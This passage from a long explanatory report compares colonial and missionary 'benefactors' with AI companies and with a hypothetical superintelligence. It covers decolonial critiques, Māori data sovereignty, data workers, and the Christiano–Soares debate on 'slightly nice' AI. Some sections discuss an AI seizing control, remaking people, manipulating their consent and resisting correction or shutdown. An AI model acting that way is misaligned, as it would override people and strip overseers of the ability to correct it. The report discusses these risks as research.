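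Young children need adults to overrule them for years, so the safeguards have to work differently. Most countries make schooling compulsory, but pupils usually go home in the afternoon, and their parents can complain, vote or move them to another school. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that required nearly all children to attend public schools. The Court accepted that a state could require education but ruled that it couldn't take the choice of school away from parents.

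Canada's 1920 attendance law gave First Nations parents no such choice, and no tribunal to appeal to.

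## How have critics used colonial history to judge AI development?

Since about 2020, a number of writers have compared the AI industry to a colonial power. In these *decolonial critiques*, they argue that present institutions continue patterns of colonial power and that we should judge them by that history. The colonizer is a company or a government, and AI is a tool it uses, as the French used railways in West Africa.

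Critics accuse AI companies of taking from poorer people, mainly data and cheap labour, and of deciding for them what would help. Leopold's Congo is the obvious precedent for the taking. Deciding what would help is closer to what the 1837 committee and its Protectors did. A company could do either without the other, so evidence for one charge does not prove the other.

### Companies as imperial capitals

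Much of the later work starts from *Decolonial AI* by Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), two of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind. The paper uses the word *coloniality* for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. Historians call the ruling centre of an empire the metropole and the places it dominates the periphery. In the paper's account, technology corporations are today's metropoles and the public is on the periphery.

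One of their parallels is experimentation. Britain tested new medical practices in its colonies, and they think poorer countries now serve as test sites for software. Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017. They say it chose these countries partly for their weak data protection laws and meant to use the tools later in Britain and the United States. In Kenya's case, the claim about later use in the United States is doubtful, because the firm had already worked on the 2016 American election.

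Mohamed and colleagues want AI researchers to replace "technological benevolence and paternalism" with solidarity, in practice by designing systems together with the people those systems will affect. They also admit that dividing the world into metropole and periphery can oversimplify it.

### Data taken as land once was

Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, focus on how companies take data. They argue that data exists only because companies have arranged daily life so that it leaves records they can collect. They therefore reject businesspeople's description of data as the new oil, which implies that it was already there to be extracted.

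Couldry and Mejias draw their historical parallel from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who approved of colonial conquest. Schmitt thought that the conquerors of the Americas took the land without following existing law, and that a new legal order then formed around the seizure. Their superior knowledge supposedly justified this, so a scientific map of a territory could count as a title to it. Couldry and Mejias see the same sequence in data. Companies began monitoring people continuously and said that this would produce a higher kind of knowledge. Later laws, such as the European Union's 2018 data protection regulation, mostly governed what companies did with the data and left the continuous collection in place.

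One weakness of the parallel is that a family that loses its land can no longer farm it, while someone whose photographs help to train an image generator still has the photographs. Couldry and Mejias think people lose the space to be themselves without someone watching. That loss is real, but a lawyer in London suffers it about as much as a farmer in Kenya does, which makes it less like colonialism.

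These critics also reject the popular proposal that people should own their data and be able to sell it. This seems to conflict with their complaint that colonized people were never asked for their consent. Their best reason is that companies find patterns across many people's data and use those patterns to judge others, so one person's consent can affect people who never gave theirs.

### Help designed somewhere else

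Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, has more to say about benevolence. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images, and it spoke of humanitarian aid and "connecting the unconnected". Birhane says that many Africans heard an old message in this: "we know what these people need, and we are coming to save them." (These are her words, not Facebook's.)

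Her better examples are of interventions that poorly fit the places where they are used. Mammograms have reduced deaths from breast cancer in rich countries, but a study she cites found that they would do little in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Examination by hand suits these patients better. The error account of paternalism predicts mistakes like this.

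She is less convincing on finance. She regards lending apps and mobile money in Kenya as ways to profit from the poor, and the main mobile network did make large profits. But the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that its M-Pesa service had lifted about 2 percent of Kenyan households out of poverty. Critics dispute the figure, but many Kenyans plainly find sending money by phone useful.

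Birhane doesn't reject AI, or even Western AI. She praises a Kenyan researcher's system for spotting disease in cassava plants and wants more work that starts from a local problem.

### A promise to benefit humanity

The journalist Karen Hao brought the argument to a much wider public with *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Interviewed by Kuo (2025), in *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’*, she lists five features that AI companies share with empires:

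- they claim resources that aren't theirs, such as the personal data of people who never agreed to its use in AI;
- they exploit labour, including moderators on very low pay;
- they control knowledge, because most AI researchers now depend on them;
- they say they must outrun an evil empire, which is now usually China;
- they act under a civilizing mission.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all humanity. In 2019 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI could eliminate poverty, solve climate change and cure a huge amount of disease. Hao thinks such promises work as the civilizing mission did, by giving the company a moral reason to keep expanding. She told The Intercept (2026) that the promise also changes with the audience, and that Altman describes AGI to consumers as an amazing assistant and to Congress as something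 that will cure cancer.

This is a good point, and it recalls Mill's exception for despots, under which the ruler decides what counts as improvement. But Hao also told Kuo that neither the people who expect AGI to bring utopia nor those who expect it to bring disaster have any evidence. AI's progress since then has made that claim much harder to defend, though her parallel doesn't depend on it. Missions did teach people to read, and AI could cure diseases while a few companies still chose everybody's future.

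The parallel is weakest for ordinary users of ChatGPT, who signed up by choice. It fits people who had no chance to refuse, such as those living near a new data centre. Hao's best-known example is a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, which she wrote could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the local population. That figure was wrong because a government document had given the wrong unit, and the corrected claim is only that the data centre could use more water than the population does.

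### Te Hiku Media

Hao's favourite alternative comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand. The station had more than 30 years of recordings, around 1,000 hours of Māori speech according to The Spinoff. It wanted people learning the language to be able to use the recordings, but few fluent speakers had time to transcribe so much audio.

In 2018 the station asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud for a speech recognition system. In ten days, about 2,500 people produced some 300 hours of labelled speech. Hao told the AI Now Institute that the station's staff kept asking the community whether it wanted the technology, and decided never to give the data to big technology companies.

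Companies soon tried to buy the rights, and Te Hiku refused. Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* reports that Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, recalled earlier generations being beaten for speaking Māori. "And now they want to sell our language back to us as a service," he said.

The station does let outsiders use its tools, under a *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, licence. Kukutai (2024) explains that the terms draw on tribal protocols. Developers who connect to its language software may not use it for surveillance or tracking, or to build their own collections of Māori text and speech. Mahelona (2022), who helps run Te Hiku, adds in a presentation that benefits must go back to the community the data came from. According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, the station also leads a seven-year project to help smaller Indigenous communities build their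 own language tools, though the government pays for it.

Te Hiku's refusal protected little beyond its own archive, because a community can't stop a company from using recordings that are already online. In 2022 OpenAI released a speech recognizer called Whisper, which it had trained on audio from the internet, including more than a thousand hours that it classed as Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected publicly that nobody had asked Māori.

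### The CARE principles

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and activists, published four principles for handling data about Indigenous peoples:

- *Collective benefit*: the people the data comes from should gain from its use.
- *Authority to control*: they should decide who may use it and how.
- *Responsibility*: users should be able to show how their work supports those people's self-determination.
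- *Ethics*: people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

The alliance was responding to FAIR, an earlier set of scientific standards for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These standards help data circulate, but they don't cover who should control it.

Authority to control is the most important CARE principle, because a company could promise the other three and still make every decision itself. It is also the hardest to apply. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku's contributors keep ownership of their recordings, but it quotes a Māori expert who calls individual ownership of data a European idea, because knowledge about a family or tribe belongs to many people. If he is right, a speaker who wants to sell her own recordings to Google may need other people's permission. Julia Martinez had a similar problem at Santa Clara Pueblo, where she objected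 to the community's authority.

### Whose values should a model follow?

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system behave according to some set of values. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) argues that companies align language models in a colonial way, because they assume their own morality is right for everyone. Companies train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Varshney asks, "Helpful to whom? Harmless to whom?" Missionaries also thought their values were simply correct.

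Varshney draws an alternative from Hindu thought, which distinguishes duties common to everyone from *viśeṣa-dharma*, what is right for a particular person in a particular situation. A soldier can believe in non-violence and still rightly fight in battle. He sets four requirements for decolonial alignment:

1. Developers must be able to adjust a model to their users' norms and local regulations.
2. Values that depend on context should come from the communities that will use the model.
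3. People should be able to express values in forms other than commands, such as stories.
4. The process must be cheap enough for those communities to afford.

His practical example is UlizaLlama. Jacaranda Health, which works in East Africa, took a model that Meta had released openly, trained it further on 322 million tokens (word fragments) of Swahili, and taught it to answer questions about health and farming. Jacaranda could not have adapted a closed model so freely.

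Varshney works for IBM, which belongs to an alliance that promotes open models, so his employer has a stake in this conclusion. That doesn't make it wrong, but his argument has other problems. He calls it paternalistic to argue that models with few controls are too dangerous. Sometimes it is, but a company that stops its model from helping someone build a weapon is protecting other people, which Mill's harm principle allows. Letting developers choose the values moves power to them, and they may know their users no better than the first company did. One of his own examples of viśeṣa-dharma, a doctor who may lie to a patient to spare him a shock, is a clear case of paternalism.

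### Whether "colonialism" is the right word

Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012) that decolonization means giving Indigenous peoples back their land and life. They objected to talk of decolonizing schools or research methods because it lets settlers feel better without giving anything up. The paper isn't about AI, but its objection would also apply to a company that said it had "decolonized" its training data, since doing so wouldn't return any land.

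Others object that colonialism meant conquest and killing, and that the word loses its force when people apply it to a phone app. Hao grants that AI companies don't use "the same overt violence and brutality", in a passage collected in Goodreads' *Empire of AI Quotes*. Couldry and Mejias say they use the word literally, but only for colonialism's long-term function of taking resources and making this seem normal.

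The objectors seem mostly right about the word. Low pay and careless data collection are bad enough to criticize without it, and the comparison invites people to argue about the Congo instead. Te Hiku is the exception, because a colonial government took Māori land and suppressed the Māori language, and descendants of the people it harmed now guard the recordings.

### Many people want these products

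A 2024 Ipsos survey found that 80 percent of people in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, so its samples in poorer countries lean towards educated, urban people, but the gap is large.

Birhane saw the same enthusiasm at a technology conference in Morocco and called it blind trust. She may be right about some of the people there, but a critic who treats Africans' objections to AI as insightful but their enthusiasm as naive does what the 1837 committee did when it heard that people near the St Clair River didn't want houses.

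A better answer for critics is that people can want both a product and some control over it. The Mississauga wanted oxen, schools and the deeds to their land.

### Data workers, markets and courts

AI companies also answer to customers and courts, which colonial governors mostly did not. The treatment of workers who label data and screen disturbing material for these companies is a good test of how much this accountability helps.

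Sama, an outsourcing firm with a large office in Nairobi, began as a charity that aimed to reduce poverty by giving people digital work. A randomized trial led by economists at MIT found that people it trained and referred for jobs later earned more than people it didn't. But in 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Sama's workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The jobs may have been better than the alternatives while still leaving workers very little say. People in a collapsing economy can't bargain for much. Posada (2026), who interviewed 38 data workers, mostly in Venezuela, argues in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* that the industry depends on existing inequality.

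Little solid evidence shows how common bad conditions are. Cunyan Ma, a student mapping the industry, says in Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) that most of what we know comes from anecdotal reports.

Kenyan workers formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023 (Mathenge, *Data Workers Organizing*), and *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes a newer Data Labelers Association. In 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that former Facebook moderators could sue its owner, Meta, in Kenya, even though the contractor Sama had employed them. That December, President William Ruto backed a change in the law to protect companies from such lawsuits, because he wanted the jobs they provide.

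Nigeria shows the same mixture. In April 2025 a tribunal upheld a $220 million penalty against Meta over its treatment of Nigerian users' data, and Meta warned that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram there. These users had far more protection than Maqoma did, because a regulator acted for them, but Meta could still threaten to withdraw services that the country's small businesses depend on.

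### What would show that recipients defined the benefit

Consultation by itself shows little, since a company can hold a meeting and then do what it had already planned. It shows more if the company asked before it had a product, and if it can name something it changed or abandoned because the intended recipients objected. Facebook simply announced its map, whereas Te Hiku asked its community whether they wanted speech recognition at all.

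It also matters who chooses the measure of success. If a company counts users, nearly everything it offers will look successful. Māori speakers might prefer to count the children who speak the language at home.

People should also be able to leave later, take their data with them, and keep everything they had before. UlizaLlama is part of Jacaranda's text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. Its users could help decide which questions it should answer well and what it should never tell them. A woman who stops using it should still get the same care at her clinic.

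## What does this history say about an AI that is slightly kind to humans?

In the decolonial critiques, the benefactor is a company or a government, and AI is its tool. Some researchers worry that the AI itself could become the benefactor. They imagine a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task, taking control of the world and deciding what to do with people. Even if it cared about us only a tiny bit, it might treat us well, because a tiny share of its resources could be enormous by our standards.

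Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, defended the idea of this *slight kindness* in 2023. He was arguing with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the comments under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*. A 2024 post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?*, reprints much of the exchange with each speaker's name. They ended up disagreeing about what powerful humans do when weaker creatures don't want their help, a choice humans have often faced.

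### A trillionth of everything

Christiano objected to the claim, which he attributed to Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI would care so little about us that it would use our atoms for something else. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, and would probably be a mistake even if it didn't.

He defined kindness as caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping them get what they want. He thought humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on this. He argued that we care a little about cows getting what they want, rather than just liking them as scenery, though not enough to spare them when we have a reason to kill them. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him to be about 90 percent sure that an AI's share would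 be below a trillionth. That would make the AI a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know.

Christiano thought this was far too confident. If a mind has a messy mixture of preferences, there are many chances for at least a trillionth of them to be kind. Almost nothing would weed out so small a preference, because acting on it takes almost no resources. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and to seem kind. A comment on Soares's earlier post *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep humans from being a nuisance with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Even a very weak wish to keep people alive, or to get rid of them, could therefore decide what happens.

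He did find one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors weren't very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If being kind often made the AI do worse in training, it would eventually stop being kind.

### "The meaning of friendship"

Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying our preferences in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that people alive today would enjoy the future. But he doubted that the AI would care about us in the right way, or that humans care about weaker creatures in that way.

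A benefactor might not spend even a millionth of its resources on what the recipients want, because there is usually something close to it that the benefactor likes better. Soares gave the example of satisfying the preferences of all the fish for $5. He said he might pay, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that also led the fish to rise above their condition and learn "the meaning of friendship". He guessed that if humans met young aliens, we would teach them friendship too, rather than grant their wishes or leave them to mature by themselves.

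Christiano replied that normal people would notice if the creatures really disliked the help, and would try something else. Some utilitarians might carry on regardless, but he thought "most people would consult the beneficiaries".

Soares said he was thinking of a less obvious problem, that the creatures' wishes might not be very consistent, so they could approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He gave the example of teenagers, who might permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy if they could. Christiano answered that he only had to show that, by the creatures' own standards, the result wouldn't be as bad as death. He added that people who try to respect someone's preferences often turn to ideas like autonomy and self-determination. Another commenter asked why humans who were afraid of ruining the creatures couldn't just leave them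 alone.

Both men made concessions. In Soares's summary, Christiano started from about a 50 percent chance that an AI would care about others roughly as humans do, and thought arguments about human peculiarities might reduce this to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent. Soares said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing humans and "warp them in some direction it prefers", rather than kill them. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly raised the chance of this to at least 1 in 1,000, and wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude.

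Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about what happens to humans in a way that conflicts with our preferences. He was replying to someone who asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of a taste for arbitrary power over others, and his argument doesn't rule that out. If keeping humans alive takes so few resources that a faint preference can bring it about, remaking them may take few resources too.

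### Caring in the wrong way

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the problem in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, supposes that an AI has somehow picked up a faint preference for "free people getting what they want". They list ways this could still go wrong:

- The AI grants every wish within a small budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
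- It keeps people apart so that they can't kill each other, and most of them ruin their minds or lives with badly chosen wishes.
- It builds us a small world and satisfies all our desires there, including those for spite and revenge.
- It governs us by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It lets humanity change, but steers the change towards its own strange preferences.
- It counts nearly all living things as people, and builds a paradise for nematode worms.
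- It moves our minds into a simulation and leaves us alone there, and the first people to master the simulation become permanent dictators.

They call these examples rather than predictions because they expect an AI not to care about us at all. Colonial history is relevant to only some of the examples. Officials and missionaries often governed people by fixed values and steered how those people changed, but they rarely erred by granting too many wishes.

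Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's kindness to be distorted because its preferences would interfere with one another. They point out that even people who love nature might eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children, and that an AI that liked humans would probably want to change some things about them too. Richard Henry Pratt, who founded the Carlisle school, liked his pupils and wanted to change many things about them.

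The philosopher Joe Carlsmith helps explain what was missing from Pratt's kind of caring. In an essay on how to treat agents whose values differ from ours, he asks what human niceness consists of, and answers that a nice agent responds directly to what others want. If some aliens don't want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill them, whatever else you value. Such reasons aren't always decisive, because a sadist's wishes shouldn't win just because he has them. But Carlsmith thinks we should help such aliens "on their own terms" when we can do so easily, and shouldn't oppress them.

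He also thinks niceness involves respecting boundaries. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who mainly want to make paperclips with their own money. A liberal might think this a sad waste, but she leaves them to it because what they do in their own garages is their business.

Pratt cared a great deal about Lakota children, but he didn't treat their parents' wish to bring them up as Lakota as a reason to leave them at home. More caring of that kind would just have led to more schools. Christiano's definition of kindness is closer to Carlsmith's niceness, since it counts only help that gets weak agents what they want. But the US government spent far more than a millionth of its budget on Indian boarding schools, so someone who looks only at spending could easily mistake Pratt's kind of caring for Christiano's.

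Carlsmith claims that humans often have an ethic of respecting boundaries, or at least that liberals do "on their current self-interpretation". The qualification is wise, because John Stuart Mill, who was as liberal as anyone in 1859, left whole peoples out of his principle of liberty. Carlsmith also accepts, as nearly everyone does, that outsiders may cross a boundary to stop child abuse. Canadian officials had a similar exception for children they judged badly cared for. Such an exception can be right in principle and still do great harm if the stronger party alone decides when it applies.

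### Objections and what followed them

Christiano claims that most people would ask the beneficiaries and stop if they objected. He and Soares argued about this mainly from intuition, using fish and imaginary aliens as examples. Because the claim is about human behaviour, missions and residential schools offer some evidence on it. Christiano, Soares, Carlsmith and the 2025 supplement don't draw on this history, so the inferences that follow are this report's own.

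Other writers do compare AI with colonialism directly, but only briefly. A commenter on *Moral extension risk* notes that human civilizations have not treated less developed ones very kindly. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* looks at conquest from the weaker side, partly with AI in mind, and says missionaries were less violent than soldiers but keener to stamp out other religions. That fits the history of the missions fairly well, and it means a gentler conqueror won't necessarily leave people more of their own way of life.

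The record counts against Christiano on the narrow question of what benefactors do when people object. When First Nations parents kept their children at home, Canada made attendance compulsory. When Hopi parents did the same, the US government sent soldiers. The visitors who wanted Helene Thiesen for the Danish scheme kept pressing her mother. These benefactors knew that people objected, and in Canada and the United States they went on overriding the objections for generations.

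Soares's guess about friendship describes the civilizing mission rather well, but he was too generous in picturing recipients who agree to each step and end up terribly off. That may have happened to some of the people who entered California's missions. But most of the parents in the boarding school cases could see where the first step led and refused it.

### What counts for Christiano

Christiano claimed only that kind humans wouldn't do something the recipients considered as bad as death, and the record supports that claim better. Benefactors seldom wanted the deaths of the people they were helping. Even Duncan Campbell Scott's stated aim was to absorb Indigenous people, not to kill them. The Hopi, the Cree and the Lakota survive, and so do their languages, though with far fewer speakers.

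People died in large numbers under benefactors who hadn't set out to kill them. The friars at Santa Cruz grieved over the deaths and kept recruiting. An AI with similar priorities could be fond of people and still let many of them die for something it valued more. Absorption is also a kind of death for a people, even if its members survive, and this is roughly what Soares meant by warping.

Dissenters such as Bartolomé de las Casas, John Philip and Lucy Affleck are also evidence for Christiano's view. Christiano suggests thinking of a mind as a small economy of competing parts and asking what fraction of them are kind. If we think of an empire the same way, these dissenters show that the fraction was certainly above zero.

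These people didn't get a share of the empire's resources to use as they liked. Most of them also supported the aim and objected only to the method, as Peter Bryce did. A kind minority can lose every important decision if the majority wants something incompatible with what the minority wants.

Christiano could fairly reply that colonial governments had land and revenue at stake, while an AI would have to give up only a trillionth of what it had. This reply works well for the cases driven by greed, but it is weaker for Pratt or the organizers of the Greenland scheme, who gained little by overruling anyone and did it because they thought they were right.

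### Whether people learned to stop

The best historical evidence for Christiano's view is that norms changed. Tribes now manage billions of dollars a year of the Indian Health Service's budget. That is again far more than a millionth of federal spending, and this time tribes decide much of how to use it. Much of the money pays for obligations the government took on in exchange for land, so not all of it counts as kindness. Most countries have also voted for the UN declaration on Indigenous peoples' rights.

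*Is the ethics of interaction with primitive peoples already*, a short forum post, asks whether an AI with the ethics of people who now condemn colonialism would be unlikely to disempower humanity, and whether such an ethics is stable. The answer depends partly on why people came to condemn colonialism. If powerful people changed their minds after thinking harder, a very intelligent AI might do the same. If they changed because recipients organized, sued and voted, an AI that nobody could sue or vote out might never change.

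These explanations are hard to separate because kindness and leverage often occurred together. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* compares Australia, which Britain treated as nobody's land, with New Zealand, where British officials signed a treaty with many Māori chiefs in 1840. The Māori still lost most of their land, but they fared noticeably better than Aboriginal Australians. British settlement of New Zealand began about 50 years after that of Australia, when a humanitarian movement was strong and the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment. But the Māori also had leverage, since they had muskets, fortifications and goods to trade.

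North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is a clearer case because its people have never had much leverage. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, abducted six of them. The British would hold such captives for a while, treat them well and send them home with presents to make their people friendly. The two adults fell ill and died, and Portman returned the four children with gifts. Indian officials later spent decades trying to win the islanders over with coconuts, but gave up in the 1990s. India now forbids anyone to approach the island. When the islanders killed an American missionary who landed there in 2018, the authorities did not force a landing to recover his body.

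India, which has a navy, has accepted a refusal from islanders armed with bows and arrows. So a powerful state can respect the wishes of people who couldn't force it to, much as Christiano said. But that acceptance took more than a century, and India wanted nothing from the island that was worth a fight.

The change also bears on an objection from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano and Soares were arguing. In his replies to Christiano, reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?*, he says that the idea of respecting existing weak agents' preferences probably won't survive much reflection by a very powerful mind. He compares it to how people who stop believing in their ancestors' gods no longer feel they owe those gods anything. Over the past century, people who thought about colonialism mostly came to give the preferences of weaker peoples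 more weight. This is only weak evidence against him, since a century of human argument is far less reflection than he has in mind.

Overall, the history supports the view Soares was moving towards more than it supports either man's original view. It gives little reason to think that a benefactor who cares about people will kill them on purpose, but a good deal of reason to think that he will try to remake them and keep trying after they object. It can't show how likely an AI is to care in the first place.

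Christiano imagines the weaker creatures talking before the humans arrive. One hopes the humans will let them get on with their lives, since that would take so few resources. Another expects the humans to have strong opinions about how the creatures' society should look, and to change it in ways about as bad as murder. If two Hopi had had this conversation in 1880, the pessimist would have been closer to the truth for most of the next century. But the Hopi still live in Arizona and now run their own schools.

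## Where does the comparison between historical benefactors and AI fail?

The officials who dealt with the Hopi wanted things from them and often misunderstood them, but they also answered to courts and voters. A superintelligence might differ in all these ways. Some of the differences would make its care safer than a colonial government's, and others more dangerous. Few writers have compared the two in detail, so the points below that name no source are this report's own reasoning.

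| Difference | Effect on the AI case | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wouldn't need human labour | Better | Strong for cases of greed, weak for cases like Pratt's |
| It could know what people want | Better | Strong against mistakes, no help against indifference |
| It may not share human needs | Probably worse | Uncertain |
| People may have no way to correct it | Worse | The strongest of all |
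| Humans build and train it | Better | Moderate today, unknown for a superintelligence |
| People remember the cases that went wrong | History looks worse than it was | Strong on how often care harms, weak on how |

### Land and labour

Colonizers usually wanted something from the people they ruled. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats the contrast with AI as a reason for hope. It argues that conquered peoples and factory-farmed animals suffered as a side effect of someone getting something useful out of them, but that a fully developed superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to overwork or underfeed them. To keep humanity alive, it would need only the faint goodwill that would stop most people from letting a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out, if they could save it safely and with little effort.

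Being useful exposed people to exploitation, as with the Congo's rubber quotas and forced labour in French West Africa, but it also gave them some power. Pullman's workers could strike, and freed slaves could stay away from the mines. If an AI benefactor doesn't need people's work, they can't put pressure on it by refusing to work.

An AI might still want the land people live on. One commenter under the post suggests that an impatient superintelligence could turn the living world into computing hardware before it protected anyone. Someone replies that a stingy one could rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Everyone now alive would die, but on this view humanity would still have a future. Another commenter brings up Indigenous peoples and objects that "we don't get to choose what existence means".

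That objection holds even if the AI wants nothing from us, because it concerns who decides what counts as keeping people alive. Duncan Campbell Scott, for example, could have said that absorbing every Indian in Canada preserved them.

Few cases are left if we exclude those in which the benefactor stood to gain. The Greenland scheme comes close to being disinterested, and it went badly. The societies against foot-binding and GiveDirectly's grants mostly went well, but families could refuse to join the societies or to take the money. These cases are too few to show what a disinterested benefactor usually does, though they fit the idea that being able to refuse matters more than the benefactor's motives.

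### Knowing what people want

A superintelligence could know more about each family than an official in Ottawa knew about a whole reserve. It could tell who wanted a school, who wanted oxen and who wanted to be left alone. It could then avoid most of the mistakes that the error account of paternalism predicts.

Carlsmith thinks AI systems learn early on what people mean by words like "helpfulness" and "honesty", because developers first train them on a vast amount of human writing. He adds that a system can know what these words mean without caring about being helpful or honest.

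Many historical benefactors knew the views of the people they meant to help. The Saskatchewan principal who refused his pupils a student council in 1957 knew what they thought of government policy. Canadian officials made attendance compulsory knowing that parents objected.

Knowledge can also help a benefactor get his way. The 1893 ration law put pressure on parents because officials knew what hungry families needed. An AI that could predict which argument, bribe or threat would work on each person could get nearly everyone's consent, but that consent might mean no more than a hungry parent's.

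People may also have no wishes on some questions for an AI to discover. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes the humans' memoirs. In one, the humans are allowed to take only actions that ants could recognize. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and a fungus wipes out many colonies.

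In another memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up on asking the ants what they want, and instead works out what they would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that it is meaningful to ask what ants would want if they had that understanding.

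The Hopi knew what a school was and could refuse it. People living under a superintelligence could also refuse the things they understood, but for everything else they might have to choose between a helper that withholds cures they can't understand and one that guesses what they would want. Humans would be in a better position than ants are with us, since we can ask questions and follow a good explanation at least part of the way. But knowing our wishes would probably help an AI most with everyday matters and least with the largest decisions.

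### Common needs and common words

Unlike historical benefactors, an AI can't catch a disease from the people it helps, and it has no children. Staff at Canada's residential schools could catch tuberculosis from the pupils. Benefactors and recipients both needed food and warmth, and most of them loved their children, so even a bad official had some idea of what he was taking away. The two groups also shared enough moral language for recipients to use it against their rulers, as Blaise Diagne did when he asked France for the citizenship its principles seemed to promise.

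The economist Robin Hanson expects AIs to think and act roughly like humans because people will design them to fill human jobs. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, objects that Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy will have human values. That seems right, since many colonial clerks worked in an economy whose values they didn't share.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how much AI assistants can seem like humans. One of the company's Claude models told Anthropic staff that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It had picked up a human way of talking, though it had no body. Research on the internal workings of these models suggests that they also think of their own behaviour in human-like terms.

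In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI training text includes the idea of free people getting what they want, and that humans will care a little about almost any idea they come across. But they doubt that AIs pick up preferences so easily, and they call caring about people in the right way "a narrow target".

Sharing a human nature with the people they meant to help could make benefactors overconfident, though. Pratt believed that Lakota and white children were born alike, and this convinced him that he could make them the same. An AI may have less reason to want people to resemble it, although it might want them to resemble something else. The lack of shared needs between AI and people probably makes the AI case worse, but nobody knows by how much.

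### Correction with no outside audience

Recipients who won against an institution usually had help from someone outside it. Parents of Willowbrook residents could go to a federal judge, and Phil Fontaine could speak to a television audience. English missionaries in the Congo could take their evidence to Edmund Morel, who took it to the British public. If a superintelligence had taken control of the world, there might be no court or foreign public outside its control.

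Hanson expects law and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that these restraints would still work if AIs held most of the hard power. Colonial history supports Carlsmith here, since treaties did little to restrain Canada's government.

A commenter on his essay is more hopeful, arguing that AIs won't necessarily form a single bloc. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common apart from being clever. Divided AIs might expose one another's plots. Another commenter replies that unless many of the AIs are reliably on our side, the outcome for us could be much the same.

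Rival benefactors have a mixed record. British critics of Leopold helped the Congolese somewhat, but in Canada the Catholic Church's opposition to closing residential schools helped to keep them open. Having several powerful parties helps recipients only if at least one of them takes their side.

Correction also took a long time. Nora Bernard began interviewing survivors 104 years after Canada opened its first large residential school. She could interview them because former pupils were alive and remembered what their school had done to them. An AI that could change what people want might leave nobody who still objected.

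People would therefore need to secure a way to correct the AI before it became too powerful to stop. Carlsmith compares two kinds of AI that developers might try to build. A "sovereign" AI would have values so good that they would trust it to run the future without accepting correction. A "corrigible" AI would follow instructions safely and let people shut it down or change its values. He prefers the second, partly because a corrigible AI could have somewhat strange motives and still be safe. He also notes that even a sovereign AI with perfect values would take over the world.

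A corrigible AI would be closer to a clinic that a tribe can take over or hand back under the 1975 self-determination act. But Yudkowsky and Soares think attempts to build one will also fail. *Moral strategies at different capability levels* calls deferring to others "inherently unnatural" for agents much more capable than everyone around them. Most colonial officials did not defer to the people they governed, though India's decision to leave North Sentinel Island alone shows that a much more powerful party can.

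The most serious difference between the two cases is that an AI might be impossible to correct. Canada's residential schools lasted more than a century even though the country had courts, newspapers and elections, but those institutions eventually helped survivors win redress. An uncorrectable AI could do more lasting harm than Canada's government did, even if it were just as kind.

### Who trains the benefactor

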